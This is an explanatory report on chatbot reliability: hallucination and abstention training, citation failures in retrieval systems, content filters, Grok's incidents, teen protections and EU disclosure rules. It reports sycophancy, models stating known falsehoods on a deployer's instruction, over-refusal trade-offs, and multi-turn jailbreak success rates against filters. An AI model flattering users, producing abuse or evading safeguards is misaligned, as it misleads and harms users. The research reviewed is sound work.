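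Training can also reward a model for abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an amount that varies by question for abstaining. The researchers first measure how often the model gets each question right when it can't abstain, then use this to set the abstention reward, which they adjust during training. This reward works like the threshold t. If it is 0.3, answering gives the model a higher expected reward whenever it is more than 30% likely to be right.

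*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward across several models and sets of questions. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

If the reward for abstaining is set too high, the model becomes safe but unhelpful. *KARL* finds that existing abstention methods still cause needless refusals and lower accuracy. Tests can also miss this problem. A model that never answered anything would have come fourth out of 36 under Jackson and colleagues' scoring.

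A model could instead answer and state how confident it is. This helps a user who pays attention to the number, but it does little for a third party, because "There is a 30% chance that Weber lost his licence" still damages Weber. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy even when its answers are false. A model that was always wrong would match perfectly if it always gave its confidence as zero.

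### Agreeable and warm models

Human feedback also encourages sycophancy, since assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites an experiment in which models became drastically worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined and concluded that training was the likely cause. It also describes how sycophancy could harm a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A therapist would try to disprove the fear, but a chatbot may go along with it and list unlikely ways the infection could happen.

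A friendly style can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

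The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised these rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Training alone does not explain the loss of accuracy, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, and a developer with more resources might be able to add warmth without losing accuracy. Still, a company that makes its study-help chatbot sound like a friend has good reason to test how accurately it answers unhappy students. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because most of the warm models scored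 as well as before on broad knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests at similar rates.

### What the laboratories report

The main public record of these efforts is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that, in real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, 4.5% of factual claims from the version that reasons before answering were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. Correct claims per reply fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. The two models differ in many ways, so training for accuracy may not explain the whole improvement, but a claimant could cite these figures as evidence that a model can make far fewer errors without giving much less information.

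Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that after the October 2025 update, which improved replies in sensitive conversations, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may be partly due to chance.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and so gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. It is also more likely to follow a deployer's instructions to state something it has learned is false, if the harm seems low. A deployer that gave such an instruction would find it hard to attribute the resulting falsehood to hallucination.

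The cards disclose much more about results than about methods. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the training data only as public internet material, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outsiders can't tell from this how training scored wrong answers relative to abstentions. Someone like Weber would need that information to argue that the developer had rewarded guessing, and would probably have to get it through a court order.

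### Is hallucination avoidable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, which a company might use to argue that it can't be at fault. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models, and later training can break the calibration by making a model more likely to abstain and less likely to guess.

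However, Kalai and colleagues cite mathematical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which proves that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Wachter and colleagues expect technical fixes to help only partly, because removing every falsehood before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to check against. But they don't excuse the companies, because how much weight to give truthfulness is a design choice.

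The two sides disagree less than it seems. The database program avoids errors by refusing almost everything, and nobody has built a general chatbot that never hallucinates. Eliminating errors is therefore not feasible for a general chatbot, but a negligence claim doesn't depend on eliminating them. A court would weigh the harm that reducing errors further would prevent against the useful answers that would be lost.

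How much useful information a model withholds when it is trained to be more cautious depends greatly on the topic. It would withhold many correct answers about well-known history. But without a source document, a model has almost no correct answers to give about the disciplinary records of private tradespeople, so a developer would struggle to show that training it to abstain in that case was too great a burden.

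## Tying answers to sources

The usual way to tie a chatbot's answers to sources is *retrieval-augmented generation*. As Sadeddine and colleagues describe it, software searches for documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to base its answer on them. Many products then link to the documents, and some check the finished answer against them.

### From question to cited answer

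The table lists the steps and a typical failure at each. Most of the examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The journalists who rated the answers couldn't see inside the software, so the step given for each of these failures is partly a guess.

| Step | What the software does | Typical failure | How it shows |
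|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into search terms | Drops or omits a detail, such as a date or town | Asked who won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again a month earlier |
| Search | Looks for matching pages on the web or in a company's files | Finds an old page or misses the right one | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC article from 2006 |
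| Selection | Copies the most promising passages into the prompt | Picks unsuitable passages | Perplexity used a satirical column about Tesla owners as if it were factual |
| Drafting | Has the model write an answer from the passages | Misreads a passage or adds something from memory | Gemini wrote that US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", but the cited page described a penalty for not stopping fentanyl trafficking |
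| Citation | Attaches links to statements | Links to a page that lacks the statement or doesn't exist | ChatGPT gave figures on Chinese exports, many of which appeared in neither of its sources |
| Check | Compares each statement with the cited page | Misses an unsupported statement or rejects a sound one | A false sentence reaches the user, or a correct one disappears |

An answer can go through all six steps, link to a real page and still be false. Suppose Jonas Weber's firm is Weber Electric, and in 2022 the licensing board suspended a different firm, Weber Electrical, after a house fire. A homeowner asks the chatbot whether Weber Electric has ever lost its licence. The search returns the board's pages on both firms but ranks the suspension page first because its wording is closer to the question. The software copies the paragraph about the fire into the prompt but leaves out the page's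 heading, which contains the firm's full name, address and licence number.

The model then writes that the board suspended Weber Electric's licence in 2022, and the software adds a link to the page. The final check compares this sentence with the paragraph, finds a suspension in the same year and approves it. A homeowner who opens the link sees an official page that gives a slightly different name.

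The repairs website could prevent this mistake fairly cheaply. It could look firms up by licence number instead of by name, and have the chatbot ask which firm the customer means whenever two names are similar. The mistake is harder to prevent in a tool that searches the whole web, because most people and many small firms have no number that appears on every page about them.

### The BBC/EBU study of news answers

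Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part in the BBC/EBU study. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions from their audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

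The 45% includes correct answers that lacked a usable link, so it is not an error rate. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in about 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name but linked to another site or to nothing. The test may have encouraged this, since every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. The journalists were judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work, so they may have been stricter than ordinary readers.

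Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. For example, in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors, Perplexity attributed to Birmingham City Council a statement that the BBC could not find anywhere.

The BBC had run a similar test by itself six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, although the methods and product versions differed somewhat. The assistants also became less likely to refuse to answer. In the international study, they refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions.

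The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which describe versions of the assistants that are now well over a year old.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A newer study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), examined the summaries that Google places above its search results. It split 7,583 overviews of trending searches, collected in March and April 2026, into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these unsupported claims appeared in none of the cited pages, but cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. For example, one overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while the cited page explained that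 the spacecraft would only loop around it.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result when they put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the linked pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation, give or take about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, Google's overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

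Part of the gap arises because the health questions were longer and harder than the trending searches, about half of which concerned sport. The tests also differed. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages cited for that statement, which are the pages a reader reaches by clicking the links beside it.

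Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between those scores and how well the citations supported the text. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. This may be because the model answers mostly from what it learned in training and the software then looks for pages that fit the answer, but the study could not test this.

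The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar pattern. The AI company Oumi found that Google's answers became more accurate with Gemini 3, but that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Links alone are therefore weak evidence of reasonable care. A company would have stronger evidence if it kept records of which passages the model received and how closely its answer followed them.

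### Checking each claim automatically

A company can run this kind of test on an answer before showing it to anyone. In the method Xu and colleagues used, a model first breaks the answer into single facts and replaces pronouns with names, so that "it lost its licence in 2022" becomes a complete statement about a particular firm. The model then checks whether the full text of the cited pages supports each fact.

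Both stages can miss errors. A manual check of 100 overviews found that extraction had missed about 17% of the facts, so verification would never examine them. In a sample of 100 claims, human reviewers agreed with verification on all 60 it had marked as unsupported or conflicting and on 38 of the 40 it had passed. Forty claims are too few to show how many unsupported claims it passes overall. If 5% of the 87,204 claims it passed in total were unsupported, it would have missed about 4,360 and caught only 71% of the unsupported claims it checked.

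A stricter checker catches more unsupported statements but also rejects more supported ones. Agnoli and colleagues compared the verdicts of HallOumi, an open-source model built for this task, with human verdicts on 100 statements. Their figures imply that HallOumi flagged 30 of the 33 statements (91%) that people considered unsupported. It also flagged 16 of the 67 that people considered supported, so a website that deleted every flagged statement would lose about a quarter of its supported ones. Both rates are rough because the sample is small.

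The check also takes computing time and makes the user wait. AI Overviews cite a median of eight pages, so the checker may have to read far more text than the answer contains. The repairs website would usually need to check only one short page from the register, which makes it harder to argue that the precaution is too expensive.

Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check that needs no source, in which a model abstains if its answers to the same question differ. The check works best on invented facts, because they tend to change from one attempt to the next. It would do little about the confusion between Weber Electric and Weber Electrical, since the model would probably receive the same misleading paragraph every time.

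### Limiting a tool to approved documents

A company can also restrict the search to documents it has chosen, which keeps out some very poor sources. In the BBC/EBU study, Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and ChatGPT relied on a Reddit discussion to explain voting in eastern Germany. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study in which a detector labelled as AI-generated about 16% of the pages it could classify. Such detectors make mistakes, but a tool that searches the open web may well be repeating another model's errors.

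The restriction has to be built into the search, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough. When the American broadcaster NPR asked Gemini to use NPR's reporting where possible, Gemini presented its answer as "drawing from NPR sources" and listed 11 links, none to NPR.

Models still make errors when they search a carefully maintained collection. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested three legal research tools that search the databases of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and published the results as *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). On more than 200 questions, each tool gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support its answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 did worse without a legal database. The companies have since changed their products, so these are not current error rates, but they show that a model can misread a genuine case as easily as a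 news article.

Some lawyers who filed invented cases told courts they had thought ChatGPT was equivalent to a curated database such as Westlaw, according to Restrepo and colleagues. Using a real database would have prevented the invented cases, but might not have prevented other citation errors. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, including misquotations and rulings attributed to the wrong source. Software that only confirms that a case exists would miss most such errors, so a lawyer still has to read the case.

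A closed collection also has gaps, and a model may treat missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. A Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. If a page were missing from the repairs website's copy of the register, its chatbot could make the same mistake and tell a customer that an electrician had a clean record. The chatbot should instead say that it found no record and give the date of the copy it searched.

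A narrow choice of sources can also make answers one-sided. Copilot answered a question about the 2026 World Cup using only pages from FIFA, the organiser, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football". Relying on a single source hardly matters for licensing questions, because the board's register is the authority on who holds a licence. But the register contains nothing about whether an electrician is punctual or charges fair prices, so a chatbot limited to it would have to leave those questions unanswered.

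### How often people open the sources

Citations protect readers directly only if readers open them, which they rarely do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The researchers tracked only the first three links in each overview, so the true share may be higher.

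The overviews may also discourage people from looking elsewhere. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an overview appeared and in 15% when it did not. They were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an overview. These differences could have other causes, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

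People say they would check sources much more often than these records show. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which 34% said they would click on at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview, compared with 26% of ChatGPT users. The browsing records are better evidence because they show what people did rather than what they expected to do.

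People seldom look at an answer's sources, even when asked to judge its accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, yet most of the chatbots received satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result fits the browsing data.

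A company can therefore hardly argue that users were responsible for checking an answer because it came with a link, since the company could have foreseen that almost nobody would click it. Showing the relevant sentence from the source next to the answer, with the firm's full name and licence number, would probably help more. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were more willing to hover over a reference than to click it, which suggests that people will look at a source if it takes almost no effort.

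Links are more useful to someone with a strong reason to check. If Weber learns of the false answer, he can follow the link to the page about Weber Electrical and tell the website's operator which two firms the chatbot confused.

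## Preventing and filtering toxic content

Better sources would not have stopped the study-help chatbot from insulting the student. To prevent such replies, companies combine safeguards built into the model with others that check its conversations from outside.

### The layers of protection

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes abusive text before pre-training | Provider | The model composes abuse that no training text contained |
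| Refusal training | Rewards the model for declining harmful requests or answering them safely | Provider | The effect weakens in unusual or very long conversations |
| Written behaviour rules | Describe good and bad replies for the people and programs that train and grade the model | Provider | The rules overlook a situation |
| System instructions | Tell the model how to behave at the start of every conversation | Deployer, within the provider's limits | One careless edit affects every conversation |
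| Input filter | Checks the user's message before the model answers | Provider, deployer or both | A harmful request looks harmless |
| Output filter | Checks the reply before the user sees it | Provider, deployer or both | The filter underestimates how serious a reply is |
| Account action | Restricts or bans users who break the rules | Provider, deployer or both | It usually comes after the harm |
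| Human review | Has staff examine serious or uncertain cases | Provider, deployer or both | There are too few reviewers, or they act too late |

Data cleaning is not enough by itself. Henderson and colleagues explain that a model can produce harmful text even if no single document in its training data was harmful. For example, a model that has learned enough chemistry to help design medicines has also learned something about poisons. Removing every mention of suicide would also probably make the model worse at recognising a student in danger.

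In refusal training, developers collect requests the model should not fulfil, choose good replies and reward the model for producing similar ones. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. GPT-5 also uses safe completions, a method in which the model gives as much help as it safely can, so a nurse who asks about overdoses might get general information instead of a refusal.

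OpenAI's written rules for sensitive conversations describe both ideal and undesirable replies. The company uses them to train the model and to grade it afterwards, so a situation the rules don't cover may be missing from both the training and the grading.

The study-help website can't retrain the model, but it can write system instructions telling it never to insult a student and to give a helpline number if one mentions self-harm. Writing them costs almost nothing, but the model may not follow them, so the website also needs a filter that can stop a reply.

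Human reviewers handle only a small share of cases. In August 2025 OpenAI said it sent conversations to a small team if a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. The team could ban the account, and the company could inform the police if the threat was imminent. OpenAI did not report self-harm conversations to the police because it considered them too private.

### How a filter decides what to block

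A filter is often a smaller model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each message a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the system blocks every message that scores above a chosen threshold. "This exam is killing me" might score 0.2, a nurse's question about overdoses 0.6, and a veiled encouragement of suicide 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would block the encouragement but also the nurse's question, while a threshold of 0.8 would let both through.

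Even an accurate filter can block more harmless messages than toxic ones if toxic messages are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are toxic, and that a filter blocks 95% of the toxic messages and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 toxic messages and 9,990 harmless ones. The filter classifies about 99% of all messages correctly, but fewer than one in eleven of the messages it blocks is toxic.

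Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but lets more toxic messages through. If the filter now catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%, it blocks 800 toxic messages and 999 harmless ones. The company avoids about 9,000 false refusals, but 150 more toxic messages get through. That may be acceptable for ordinary insults, but hardly for encouragement of suicide. Under Judge Hand's test, a company could therefore justify a different threshold for each kind of harm.

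The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and says that detecting a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. If a false alarm only causes the chatbot to show a helpline number, it does little harm, so the threshold can be low. Human review is much more expensive. At one minute each, the 10,940 messages flagged at the lower threshold would take about 182 hours to read, so companies usually have another program check flagged messages first.

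### What filters catch, and at what cost

In early 2025 Anthropic tested a pair of filters, one for prompts and one for answers, against 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get dangerous information about weapons. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

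*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three newer ones. In the version meant for everyday use, a check that needs very little compute examines the model's internal signals and passes some conversations to a heavier check, which judges the question and answer together. This version was the hardest for human testers to defeat and used the least compute, and the researchers considered its refusal rate on real traffic acceptable. If the heavier check uses 20 units of compute per conversation, and the lighter one uses 1 and passes on 5% of conversations, average use falls from 20 units to 2.

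Weapons information is a fairly narrow subject, and filters can do much worse elsewhere. *Conf-Guard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta lets anyone download, on attacks designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards over several messages. It also tested a new method that builds on the filter's scores. The table shows the share of attacks caught, calculated from the published rates of successful attacks.

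| False refusals allowed | Llama Guard 3 alone, checking prompts | New method, checking prompts | New method, checking prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 26% | 33% | 38% |
| 15% | 35% | 37% | 43% |

The percentages are based on only 89 attacks, and most have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. But even with 15% false refusals, which few companies would tolerate, more than half the attacks got past the filter. In these tests the filter judged messages without the earlier conversation, which may partly explain the poor result.

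People who want harmful output can disguise a request, spread it over several messages or keep rephrasing it until something works. Companies can't anticipate every attempt, but they can notice when one account triggers the filter repeatedly in a short time, so acting against accounts is useful even when individual checks fail.

A model can be cautious without refusing many harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences, a mix of toxins and harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Screening biological sequences is very different from filtering abusive chat, but a company that blocks a third of legitimate questions would need to explain why it couldn't do as well as Opus.

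An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that filters trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Filters can also miss abuse in languages that were rare in their training data, and these are often the languages in which Jain and colleagues found models to be more toxic. A company should therefore measure missed abuse and false refusals separately for each language and major dialect its users speak.

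### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, so a toxic reply can reach many more people than one in a private chat. In May 2025 it posted Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system instructions and published those instructions, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

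A worse failure followed two months later, when xAI installed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic claims. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations may be right, since the old instructions could have made the model more likely to imitate the people it was answering.

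Neither explains why nothing stopped the posts before they appeared. xAI first said it had now "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This suggests the output filter had been missing or inadequate. The company also deleted posts, paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and published the new instructions. Turkey restricted access to Grok after it insulted the country's president.

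xAI would find it hard to call the July failure unforeseeable. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after release, because users had provoked it into racist posts. The events of May had also shown xAI that a change of instructions could affect Grok's public replies within hours. Running every update against a few hundred provocative posts before release would have been a cheap precaution.

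### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload photographs of real people, some of them children, and have Grok undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. In her view, the company had removed safeguards or chosen not to build them in order to move fast and seem edgy.

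X initially emphasised punishment. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports its warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. But banning a user does not undo the harm to the person in the picture. Later in January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

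Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on it in October. It also remained concerned about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, although X had become faster at it, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X must now account for how it handles users' reports of such content, and has sent Ofcom its first quarterly report (Ofcom, 2026).

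The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the service or closely connected to it. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU's ban on systems that produce such images is now in force, but Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones. The lack of a decision after nearly a year gives her doubt some support, although complex investigations often take that long.

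### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, as families were beginning to sue over suicides, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company explained only that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as the conversation grows.

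One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hours of despairing messages can outweigh what it learned from mostly short training examples. Its tendency to agree with the user probably makes this worse. Another likely reason is that a filter that checks one message at a time misses gradual changes. A question about the dose of a medicine looks ordinary unless the filter also checks the student's message from an hour earlier saying he wanted to die.

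OpenAI also admitted that its filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and began adjusting their thresholds. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and plans to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. By October, OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis helplines. It estimated that these changes and an updated model had reduced undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use.

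OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later addition, safety summaries. If a user shows signs of serious danger, a separate model writes a short note, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updates improved the rate of safe replies by 50%. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

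The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A summary that wrongly records a suicide plan would itself be a hallucination, and might make the chatbot needlessly cautious for some time. But users in OpenAI's tests did not notice a loss of quality in everyday conversations, which suggests that needless caution is a small problem.

### Independent tests of the protections for teenagers

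In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies stricter rules to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and rules against romantic language and emotional dependence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compared ChatGPT before and after the launch, using the same questions and kinds of accounts. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies.

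ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT became less likely to name a crisis helpline. When clinicians thought a prompt required a crisis resource, the share of replies naming one fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

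OpenAI disputes the findings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that, in its own larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed helplines to under-18s more often during the same period. Both results could be true, because the institute chose difficult prompts while OpenAI counted ordinary use. OpenAI's count does not show whether the helplines appeared in conversations where users needed them, so the institute's test is better evidence on that point.

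The parental alerts were also unreliable. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The four alerts they received came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing happened before the link was complete. Fowler, whose institute ran the tests, said that alerts also failed well after that period. Either way, a parent who links an account during a crisis can't rely on getting an alert in the first few hours.

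### Estimating a user's age

These protections work only if the system knows that the user is a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether someone is a minor from the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the company is unsure, it applies the stricter rules. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, which an outside company checks and deletes within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

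Age estimation involves the same trade-off as any other filter. The Decoder reports that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would be about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million underage weekly users. OpenAI has since indefinitely postponed a planned "Adult Mode" with erotic content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. A stricter setting would protect more teenagers, but more adults would have to show their face or passport to a company they may not trust.

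The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version for the whole week. OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals and may need up to two weeks, during which it applies some weaker protections.

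That delay is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which OpenAI promised to place users automatically in the teenage version if they "state their age is between 13 and 17". OpenAI may have meant the age given at registration, but a parent could easily think the promise also covered a child who tells the chatbot their age. The study-help website can avoid most of this problem by giving every account the stricter protections, since many of its users are probably minors, and letting adults ask to have them removed.

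## Warning users and disclosing limits

Some false and toxic answers get past every safeguard, so companies also tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Sometimes they do this because of a *transparency duty*, a legal obligation to tell users or authorities that content is AI-generated, or how a system works and fails. There are four common kinds of disclosure, and the homeowner asking about Jonas Weber would learn something different from each.

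| Disclosure | What the homeowner might see | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | A notice when the chat opens | No person at the website wrote it |
| This content was generated | A label, or a hidden mark that only software can detect | Where the text came from |
| This answer may be wrong | A line under the chat box | Some answers are false, but not whether this one is |
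| Published test results | Nothing, unless they look for the developer's report | How often the model failed on the developer's questions |

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 deals with the first two kinds. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of a chatbot has had to ensure that people learn they are talking to an AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health, legal or financial advice, and in conversations with children or people in distress. The study-help chatbot would therefore need a notice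 that a child can understand, and probably reminders as well.

Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. For text, the usual method is a watermark. A model often has several suitable next words, and watermarking software uses a secret key to favour some of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector can find it in a long enough passage. Short factual answers are hard to mark because they leave little choice of words, as there is almost no choice of what comes after "The capital of France is".

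A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. It requires a watermark in text of 200 tokens (word fragments) or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). That is roughly 150 English words, so a one-sentence answer about Weber would not need a watermark. The European Commission also exempts computer code, spellchecking and translation, but not summaries. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

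The code had 266 signatories by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have signed the section for providers, but xAI is not on the list. Signatories must give the public a free way to check content for their marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, someone who finds a suspicious text may have to try several companies' detectors.

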